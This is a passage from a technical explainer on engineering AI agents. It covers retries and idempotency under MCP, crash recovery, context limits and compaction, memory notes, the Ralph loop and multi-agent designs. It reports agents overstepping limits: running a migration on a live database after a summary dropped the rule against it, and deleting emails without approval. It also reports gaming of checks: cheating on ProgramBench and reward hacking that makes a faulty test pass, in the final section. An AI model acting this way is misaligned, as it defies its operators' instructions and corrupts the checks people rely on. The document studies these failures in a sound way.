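Keys work only if the receiving service supports them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with a social media tool that supports keys on Mastodon but ignores them on its other three platforms. Without a working key, an agent can check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. But on Weibo, one of those three, a new post may take three minutes to appear in the list, so an agent that checks immediately would conclude that the post had failed and publish it again. On X, the tool provides no list to check. Under the study's rules, an agent should wait out any known delay and hand the case to a person if it still can't tell whether an irreversible action worked.

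Under MCP, the people who build tools have to prevent duplicate actions themselves. In the July 2026 version of the standard, a broken connection loses the call in progress. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the call again under a new request ID, so the request ID can't serve as an idempotency key. The new version also lets a tool stop halfway to ask the user something, after which the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this is itself a retry and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A refund tool should therefore ask its questions before it pays anything.

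### Resuming after a crash

The harness can also crash partway through a job. Suppose the agent has paid the refund but not yet sent the confirmation email when its server restarts. If the agent starts over, it will request the refund again. To avoid this, the harness can save its progress after each step, as LangGraph's checkpointing does, then load the saved state and continue with the email.

Some older systems recover from a crash by replay. They rerun the program from the beginning and, for each step that had already finished, return the saved result instead of repeating the action. Replay depends on the program making the same requests in the same order, which a model may not do. On the second run it might offer a voucher first, or deduct shipping and refund $45, and the result saved for step three would then belong to an action the model didn't choose. Setting the temperature to zero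 reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. The harness should save the model's replies along with the tool results, reuse both after a crash, and call the model only for the remaining steps.

A crash can also strike after the payment but before the harness has saved the result. For this reason the harness should record what it is about to do:

```
save(step, call, key, "started")
result = run_tool(call, key)
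save(step, result, "finished")
```

If an agent restarts and finds a refund step marked "started" but not "finished", it can't tell whether the refund went through. If the payment company supports idempotency keys, the agent can safely repeat the call with the same key it used the first time. Otherwise, it has to look up the refund before trying again.

Saving only the visible text of a conversation isn't always enough to reload it. Zechner found that some providers add signed data to their model's replies and require the harness to send it back unchanged with later requests. Pi can continue a saved session with another company's model, but the transfer is imperfect because each provider records reasoning and tool calls in its own way.

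Someone on the shop's staff may also have refunded the customer by hand while the agent was down, so the agent should look up the order again before making any further payment. MCP tools that keep something open between calls, such as a shopping basket, return a label that the model passes back later, and these labels can expire. Model Context Protocol recommends stating the time limit in the tool's description and returning a clear error once it has passed, so that the model can open a new basket.

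### When an outside service changes

A service can change its format at any time, and a small team may find out only from wrong results. For example, one command might list the day's refunds, one per line, and a second might count the lines. If an update adds a header line, the count will be one too high, and neither command will report an error.

An MCP server can declare the format of its results in an output schema. It must then keep to that format, and the client should check that it does. The check would catch a missing field but not a change in `amount` from dollars to cents, because 4950 is as valid a number as 49.5. A model can often cope with a renamed field that would crash ordinary code, but this flexibility is risky here because the model may tell the customer to expect $4,950.

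Model providers' APIs vary too. Many providers copy one of OpenAI's APIs, but Zechner found that the copies differ in their details. Mistral uses a different name for the output limit, some Grok models reject the setting for reasoning effort, and providers return the reasoning in different fields. He runs tests against all the providers pi supports and still doesn't expect a new one to work without changes.

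MCP has also changed a good deal. In 2025, Zechner cited the ease of keeping information between calls as an advantage of MCP servers. The July 2026 version removed the sessions that many servers used for this, and Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that developers who relied on them would need to do some work. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. That promise covers the standard, but the company behind a server can still rename a tool at any time.

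A connector can fail without making the run look abnormal. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' runs, a mistake in a settings file gave the MCP server the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The run still cost a normal amount and partly finished the task, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable. A simple precaution is to have the harness make one harmless call to each service before it starts work and compare the result with a known answer. The refund agent could look up a test order worth $49.50 every morning and stop unless the amount comes back as 4950 cents.

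## What the model sees: context limits, summaries and memory

The model keeps nothing between calls, so a tool's result affects an agent's next step only if the harness includes that result in the text it sends. If the invoice agent moved a file at step 10, that information is available to the model at step 60 only if the history still includes it or the agent checks the folder again.

Tool output can fill the context window quickly. In the earlier cost example, the history grew by 2,000 tokens per step, so a window of 200,000 tokens would be full after 98 steps and one of a million after 498. In real runs the growth is less even, because one search may return 50 tokens and one log file 50,000. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley describes using a coding agent to build a programming language. At one point the compiler produced so many errors that their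 text alone filled Claude's window, so he gave the file of errors to Gemini and asked it for a repair plan.

### Accuracy and the length of the input

Models also become less accurate before the window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured this on 18 models by changing only the amount of text around the answer. In one experiment, the researchers took a collection of essays and inserted a sentence saying that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. They asked the model for the tip at eight input lengths, with the sentence in eleven positions. The position made no notable difference, but accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar.

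The researchers also planted near misses, such as a tip from a college professor. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. The Claude models often answered that they couldn't find the tip, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. This is worrying for agents because their histories are full of near misses. For example, a coding agent may have three versions of the same file in its context, and only the last is current.

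Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it works on retrieval for AI applications, but others report the same effect. *Slipstream* (2026) cites performance losses of 13.9 to 85% in tests where all the relevant text was still present. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents on environments with increasingly long descriptions. At 8,000 tokens, most models completed over 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew, and at the longer lengths the frontier models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

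Newer models have improved greatly at finding things in long inputs. The usual test is MRCR v2, which hides eight similar requests in a long conversation. The conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about the sea, for example, and the model has to reproduce the sixth poem. These scores come from Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), SoylentNews and Willison:

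| Model | Input tokens | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128,000 | 77% | Buntz |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 26.3% | Buntz |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% | Buntz |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | Buntz |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not stated | 32.2% | SoylentNews |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 74.0% | SoylentNews |
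| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% | Willison |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | Willison |

Progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the previous version. Still, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, hardly shows the effect on this test.

Finding a passage is easier than reasoning over a whole input. In the GraphWalks test, a model is given a long list of links in a network and must find the points that lie a certain distance from a starting point. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. As Chroma points out, the network grows with the input, which makes the task harder, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions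 harder instead. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and scores that had been high on the easier versions fell sharply.

The same gap appears in a model released on December 2, 2026. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 92.6% on a retrieval test with 4 million tokens, but 68% on LongBench v2, which requires reasoning across documents. The tests differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive. It seems that the newest models can find a fact almost anywhere in a long history but have more trouble using many facts from it at once.

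### Trimming and retrieving text

The easiest remedy is to keep unnecessary text out of the context. In The Humans in the Loop's *Making AI Agents Mainstream with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy recommends telling the model clearly what is broken instead of giving it the full output of a test run. If 500 tests pass and one fails, the harness might send only the failed test's name and error message. This also leaves out any warnings from the tests that passed, even if one of them explains the failure.

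A harness can also remove tool results after the model has used them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested one such method in the coding agent OpenCode. After each turn, the harness keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder, but only if this would free at least 20,000 tokens. The tool's name and arguments stay in the history, so the model can make the same call again. This works for a file still on disk, but a web page may have changed, and some commands aren't safe to run twice.

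With retrieval, the material stays outside the context, and the agent searches it and loads only the passages that match. Some searches match exact words. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a search for "late delivery" can find "the parcel never came".

An agent that relies on search doesn't see anything the search fails to return. Huntley describes a common case in which a coding agent searches for a function, doesn't find it, concludes that it doesn't exist and writes a second one. He added a line to the prompt telling the agent not to assume that something is missing. Retrieval also works poorly for some questions. To find which supplier raised its prices most this year, the invoice agent needs all the invoices, and the ten that best match "price increase" may not include that supplier's.

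### Compaction and the missing rule

When trimming isn't enough, most harnesses compact the history, usually when the context is 90 to 95% full. The harness asks the model to summarize the work so far, then starts a new history with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a column for tax numbers to a shop's customer table, and adds: "Do not touch the live database. Use the copy." The agent writes a script for the change and spends 80 steps fixing errors on the copy. Then the harness compacts the history, and the model writes this summary:

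```
Goal: add a tax_number column to the customers table.
Done: wrote migrations/0042.sql, fixed two errors, tests pass.
Files: migrations/0042.sql, config/database.yml
Next: run the migration and check that the shop's pages load.
```

Every line of the summary is true, and it is a good basis for finishing the job, but it omits the developer's warning. The agent opens `config/database.yml`, finds the address of the live database and runs the script there, because that is the next item on its list.

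In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in an experiment modeled on a reported incident with OpenClaw. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens using pi's summary prompt, and a scripted user message then prompted the agent to continue. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

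The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, or 8%, and in 28 of the other 75, or 37%. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction was therefore the main cause, but having it in the context didn't guarantee that the model followed it.

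In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. More instructions survived when the conversation was shorter or the user had marked them as important. Salle and colleagues studied real coding sessions with Claude Code, where far more survived. They used a model to extract 269 user instructions from 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The rates probably differ because Wang and colleagues tested weaker models and used artificial conversations in which the inserted instructions had little to do with the rest.

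In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can also recover the desired features by reading its half-finished code, whereas an instruction such as "do not touch the live database" may exist only in a message that the harness has discarded.

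Repeated compaction loses more instructions. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program, the first message contains three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one lost. These omissions occurred even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lost rules don't explain why agents began to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

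The problem hardly shows in ordinary task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. Either longer histories and extra summaries both did these models little harm, or the two effects canceled out. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. These scores are averages over at most six runs, so small differences mean little.

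Using a cheaper model to write the summaries had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score just as much but didn't lower Opus's. A small team therefore has to retest its compaction method when it changes models. Saving the full history in a file that the agent could consult did no better than a plain summary.

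The harness can matter even more with a newer model. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on an ARC-AGI benchmark with OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the benchmark's default harness, it scored 62.7% and cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, whereas earlier models relied on summaries.

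The best-tested way to protect rules is to store them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting instructions to a separate list and attach the list after each compaction. This method preserved 90 to 95% of the instructions. A developer who knows the rules in advance can put them in the system prompt, which the harness sends every time. Neither method forces the agent to follow the rules, so an agent that mustn't change the live database shouldn't have its password.

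### Starting again from a written plan

A developer can end a long session and start a new one from a document instead of compacting the history. Horthy's method, which separates research, planning and implementation, works this way. A plan differs from an automatic summary because a person can read and correct it before work continues.

The new session has only the information in the plan. If the plan says to use library B but omits that library A failed, the agent may try A again when B causes trouble. The agent's code may also depart from the plan. Horthy told The Humans in the Loop that he used to advise engineers to review the plan instead of the code. He now tells people to read the code, after his team followed his earlier advice for six months and had to replace large parts of its system.

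The planning prompt contained more than 85 instructions, including one to present design options to the user, but for about half of users the agent skipped the discussion and returned a finished plan. Horthy's co-founder cited research suggesting that frontier models can consistently follow about 150 to 200 instructions, and those in the tool descriptions and system prompt also counted toward that limit. Weaker models start missing instructions sooner. In Chroma's *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering* (2025), Horthy said that Claude Opus could get through a six-step workflow, while Sonnet would get halfway through step three and lose the rest. The team has since divided its process into seven stages with fewer than 40 instructions each, and people now review a design discussion of about 200 lines before the agent writes the full plan.

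### The Ralph loop

Huntley's method, which he published in July 2025 and named after a character in *The Simpsons*, makes the fresh start automatic. At its simplest it is one line of shell code:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Each pass of the loop starts a coding agent with an empty history and the same prompt. The prompt tells the agent to read the specifications and a prioritized to-do list, `fix_plan.md`, then choose the most important item. The agent searches the code, writes the missing part and runs the tests for it. If the tests pass, it updates the list and saves the changes with the version-control program Git. The session then ends, and the loop starts another.

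All progress is in the files, so nothing depends on a summary, and a rule in `PROMPT.md` stays intact however many passes the agent makes. Huntley insists on one item per pass because he found that results got worse as the window filled. (His own later prompt asks for ten, which he considers acceptable while things go well.) He admits that reloading the specifications every time is wasteful. Each pass also starts without the reasons for earlier choices, so he has the agent note beside each test why it matters. Otherwise a later pass may delete a test whose purpose isn't obvious.

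Huntley used this loop to build CURSED, a programming language with its own compiler. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Horthy, 2026), he had the agent write it first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig, and launched it in September 2025. The project suited the method because it was new, it had written specifications, and a compiler and tests could reject bad code quickly. Huntley expects the loop, guided by an experienced engineer, to get a new project about 90% done, and says he would never use it on an existing code base.

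A mistake in the files affects every pass. Huntley's specification defined the same keyword for two conflicting purposes, and he took a month to notice. The agent also wrote placeholder code that compiled but did nothing useful, despite a rule against it in capital letters. Some mornings Huntley woke up to find that the program no longer compiled, and had to decide whether to restore an earlier version or write new prompts to fix it. The to-do list often went wrong. He deleted it many times and ran the loop in a planning mode to generate a new one from the code and the specifications.

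The one-line loop doesn't stop when the work is good enough. Huntley uses "overbaking" to describe what happens when an agent runs too long and adds things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Horthy had one loop write specifications for a task manager and another build it, without reading the output of either. The specifications were "way off base", and the program built from them was poor. In another experiment, a loop spent six hours cleaning up his company's code. The team liked the result but never merged it, because by then it conflicted with other people's changes. His team now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change each morning.

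Anthropic released a plugin based on the method in December 2025. The plugin intercepts the end of a session and feeds the agent the same prompt again, according to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*. Horthy objects that this misses the point, which is to divide the work into small pieces with a separate context window for each. But he also told The Humans in the Loop that he wasn't sure he would recommend Ralph for production software, and that its lessons about context matter more than the technique.

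### Memory from one session to the next

An agent can also use files to carry information between unrelated jobs. During or after a session, it writes down what may be useful later, such as a user's preferences or the solution to a problem. For instance, if one of Huntley's agents needs several attempts to find the command that runs the compiler, it records the right one in a file called `AGENT.md`.

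The simplest way to retrieve notes is to load the whole file at the start of each session. The agent sees every note, but the file takes up context and tends to grow. In his prompt, Huntley tells the agent to keep `AGENT.md` brief and, in capitals, not to put status reports in it. Larger memories have to be searched, which has the same weaknesses as any other retrieval. The agent also has to recognize that there is something to search for.

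BEAM, a benchmark from 2026, tests ten memory abilities on conversations of up to 10 million tokens, roughly a year of daily use. Exabase (2026) compared its own memory system, M-1, with two others:

| Memory system | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-1 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Hindsight | 73.4% | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Honcho | 63.0% | 63.1% | 40.6% |

M-1 ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the others on the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro, so the way a system stores and finds notes can make up for a weaker model. However, Exabase sells M-1 and chose the comparison. Even by the company's own figures, M-1 missed about a third of the possible score after a year's worth of conversation. The benchmark also tests what a system can recall, but an agent with a wrong note can do more harm than one with no note.

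Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice without a supplier's name and wrongly guesses from an old email that the bank account belongs to Hartley Plumbing. It saves this as a note without recording that it was a guess. A month later it finds the note and files the next invoice under Hartley without searching the emails again. The misfiled invoices in Hartley's folder now seem to confirm the note.

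A correct note can also become outdated. If Hartley changes banks and the agent adds the new account without deleting the old one, a search may return either note or both. Chroma's near misses included a sentence of this kind, about a writing tip that someone used to think was the best, "but not anymore". An outdated note can mislead the model even when the correct one is next to it. To-do lists also become outdated, so Huntley warns the agent in the planning prompt that `fix_plan.md` may be incorrect and has it compare the list with the code.

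Several simple habits reduce these errors. The harness can store the date and origin of each note, so the model can tell something the owner said last week from a guess it made in March. A new fact should replace the old one. Someone should also read the file now and then, since a person will often spot a false note that the agent has used for weeks. Deleting everything, as Huntley does with his list, works only if the agent can rebuild the information from a better source. For bank details, the invoice agent has such a source in the shop's supplier records, which it should check before filing each invoice, whatever its notes contain.

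## Using several models or several agents

Notes, summaries and plans carry information from one session of an agent to the next, and can also carry it between agents working at the same time. In both cases, they leave out some information.

People use "multi-agent" for two designs. In one, a single agent sends different jobs to different models. It has one history and one loop, and the harness only chooses which model gets the next request. In the other, several agents each keep their own history and get information about one another's work only through messages or shared files. They may all run on the same model. Choosing between models mostly affects the price of a run, while splitting work among agents also changes what information each agent has.

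### Sending easy work to a cheaper model

A developer can choose the model for each job with a rule in code, such as "typed invoices go to the cheap model", or with a short call to a small model that judges the job's difficulty. Both methods will sometimes pick the wrong model, and the cost estimate should include those mistakes.

Suppose a shop processes 1,000 invoices a month, 800 easy and 200 hard. A strong model costs 20 cents per invoice and a cheap one 2 cents. The cheap model does as well on easy invoices but fails on half of the hard ones that the strong model would get right. The router costs a tenth of a cent per invoice and misjudges one in ten, so it sends 80 easy invoices to the strong model and 20 hard ones to the cheap model. If the strong model gets all the hard ones right, routing causes ten extra failures.

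| Setup | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $200.00 |
| Routing with no mistakes | $57.00 |
| Routing with mistakes, ignoring the ten failures | $67.80 |
| The same, if code catches the failures and the strong model redoes them | $69.80 |
| The same, if each failure costs $5 of an employee's time | $117.80 |
| The same, if each failure costs the shop $15 | $217.80 |

Routing saves money here as long as a failure costs less than $13.22. A misfiled invoice that someone notices the same day costs well under that, but one wrong refund can easily cost more. These figures also apply only if the harness picks the model before the run starts. If it switches midway, the new model has no cached copy of the history, so the shop pays full price to process all of it.

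Another approach is to run a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one only if a check fails. This works when code can do the checking, but less well when the cheap model has to decide whether it needs help. In *Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2026) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes giving Cognition's small, fast model SWE-1.5 a tool for consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. This produced savings, but SWE-1.5 was bad at deciding when to consult Sonnet and what to ask. Possible remedies include requiring at least one consultation per task, or one for every merge conflict, where two sets of code changes clash. Yan also recommends sending the stronger model the full history with a broad question, because a weak model may leave out the part that matters.

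The same setup worked better when both models were strong. Cognition has run Claude and GPT models together and chooses between them by skill, since some are better at debugging and others at writing tests. Yan reports "real gains" on the trickiest problems but gives no figures.

### What agents pass to one another

Most multi-agent systems use one of four arrangements or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | What crosses between agents | What goes missing |
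|---|---|---|
| Lead agent with subagents | A task description goes out and a short report comes back | The reasons for the task, and anything the subagent saw but didn't report |
| Pipeline of roles | Each agent's finished output goes to the next | Doubts, rejected options and the evidence behind the output |
| Writer and reviewer | A draft goes to the reviewer and objections come back | The user's wishes and the reasons for odd choices, unless the harness sends them too |
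| Parallel attempts with a vote | Only the final answers | The reasoning, including that of a correct minority |

Losing the details of a subagent's work can be useful. A subagent may read 40 files to find where a program calculates shipping costs, but the lead agent needs only the file name and line number. Leaving out the rest keeps the lead agent's history short, so it can work for longer before compaction.

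In a pipeline, a weak result can look stronger at each stage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimated a probability in sequence. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any solid evidence, and the pipeline ended with a confident number. In another case, agents criticized one another's answers, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. A vote avoids this if the agents can't see one another's answers before they finish. However, software can count votes only when the answers are comparable, such as invoice totals. If the attempts are three different programs, another model has to choose among them.

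### The dispute of 2025

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued against having agents work in parallel. In his example, agents are building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two. Sending both subagents the full original request prevents some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background may still differ in style because neither subagent can see the other's choices. Yan concluded that agents should share their full traces, and that developers should default to a single agent that works through the job in order.

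Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues for using subagents. In the system it describes, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 plans a search and starts Claude Sonnet 4 subagents to follow different leads at the same time. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents split up the companies and the system found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

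The lead agent needed instructions on how to delegate. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent only wrote "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needs a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

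The result doesn't show that teamwork itself helped, because the team also used more tokens. Compared with an ordinary chat, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed part of the gap.

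The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multiple agents because the parts of a program depend on one another. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, as Claude Code's usually did at the time. Subagents can spoil each other's work when they edit the same program, but not when they read different websites.

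The best-known study of how such teams fail dates from the same year. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They derived their categories from a close reading of 150 traces with expert annotators, whose labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then labeled the full collection. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

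- **System design, 44.2% of failures:** for example, an agent ignores the task's requirements, repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents, 32.3%:** an agent ignores what another told it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Checking the result, 23.5%:** the team stops too early, or its checks are missing or wrong.

These shares describe older models and shouldn't guide a choice of design today. They also don't show that a single agent would have done better, since single agents also repeat steps and stop too early. The 14 categories don't cover every failure. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared the categories with 1,196 failures from GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in the list. Many of the GitHub failures involved tools, APIs and infrastructure. The list also needs changes for agents that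 belong to different people and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures such as never discovering that another agent could do the job.

### One agent against several on similar budgets

A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair test has to limit how much each can use. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt at such a test. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. The others had a lead agent, a debate among equals, or both. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

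| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On command-line tasks, separate agents gained 2%, while teams with a lead agent lost 19%.

The traces show why using several agents helped most with financial questions and hurt most in Minecraft. A financial question may require news, company filings and market data, which several agents can examine at once. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget on messages about this unnecessary work.

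Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They report that separate agents amplify errors 17-fold. That figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, while the share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The budgets were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that teams with a lead agent used 27.7 turns on average, while single agents used 7.2.

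Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the number of tokens that the models spent on thinking. They start from a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has *C* could always write *M* for itself and decide from that, so in principle it can't do worse than an agent that receives only *M*.

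The argument holds only if the model uses its whole context perfectly. Real models often don't, as Chroma's tests showed, so a team of agents that pass on short messages can sometimes do better than a single agent. The theorem also doesn't cover new information, such as the web pages Anthropic's subagents fetch, which weren't in the lead agent's context. One agent could fetch all the pages, but they would fill up its context.

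Tran and Kiela used four models to compare a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require linking several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that town's river. With equal thinking budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, except at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The differences were often small. At 500 tokens, for example, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams gained little or nothing on these questions, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

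Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of agents on the airline, retail and telecom customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used. It still did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task type and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In two of these combinations the single agent scored below 45%, so the rule of thumb predicted that a team would do better, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and that took 5.5 times the single agent's typical token use. The main reason to have a policy adviser was to reduce wrong changes to the database, but it didn't measurably reduce them.

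Part of this poor result comes from a design fault. The planner didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so it requested actions that didn't exist or had the wrong arguments, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its requests exactly as written. Giving the planner the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. Their figures therefore overstate the disadvantage of a well-built multi-agent system. But a small team of developers could easily make the same mistake when building one. It can't happen with a single agent, which reads the tool descriptions itself.

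The comparisons support using extra agents for searches that divide into independent parts. They give little reason to split up a conversation with one customer or a job whose steps depend on one another. If a developer has money for extra attempts, a plain vote among them is worth trying before a team of agents with separate roles. Yang and Shi cite a study in which a vote among five attempts beat most automatically designed teams, some of which cost ten times as much.

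### One writer with helpers

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his mind. Models had become better at identifying what information another agent needs, and Cognition was using several agents in its product, though only one at a time made changes while the others searched, reviewed or advised. For larger jobs, a manager agent divided the work among child agents and combined the results. Getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read, and wrote them as if the child agents had the same context. Child agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others' work.

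Yan still considers free-form swarms of agents "mostly a distraction". Large groups of agents have built a web browser and a C compiler, but he notes that those projects had a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that setups based on elaborate prompts wouldn't last, because labs would train models to cooperate. If that happens, some of these problems should shrink without any work by small teams.

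A reviewer is probably the easiest helper to add. Cognition has one instance of Devin write code and a separate review agent check it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the context from the writer's session, because it then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and its context doesn't include hours of old errors and abandoned ideas. The writer has the user's request in its context, so it decides which objections to act on.

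An agent that reviews or backs up another may make the same errors if both use the same model. Training determines which facts a model gets wrong and how it reads an ambiguous instruction, and a fresh context doesn't change that. For example, if a writer agent reads the date 03/04/2026 on a European supplier's invoice as March 4 instead of April 3, a reviewer built on the same model may misread it the same way.

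A reviewer agent can miss many more mistakes when it shares the writer agent's weaknesses. Suppose the writer makes a mistake in 10% of jobs and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, 2% of jobs still contain a mistake after review. But if half of the writer's mistakes come from a shared weakness, and the reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the rest, 6% of jobs still contain a mistake.

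Yan argues that two agents running on the same model differ more than people expect, because they respond to their context and have no pride in earlier work. The bugs that Cognition's reviewer finds partly support this, since they are mistakes that the writer made and the reviewer caught, but a count of those bugs leaves out any mistakes that both agents missed. A reviewer running on a different model may catch some of these, though models trained on similar text can have similar weaknesses. It is safer to check the work against outside evidence. For example, the invoice agent could compare the date with the supplier's payment terms, or a test could run the code.

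### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to say so if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input alone.

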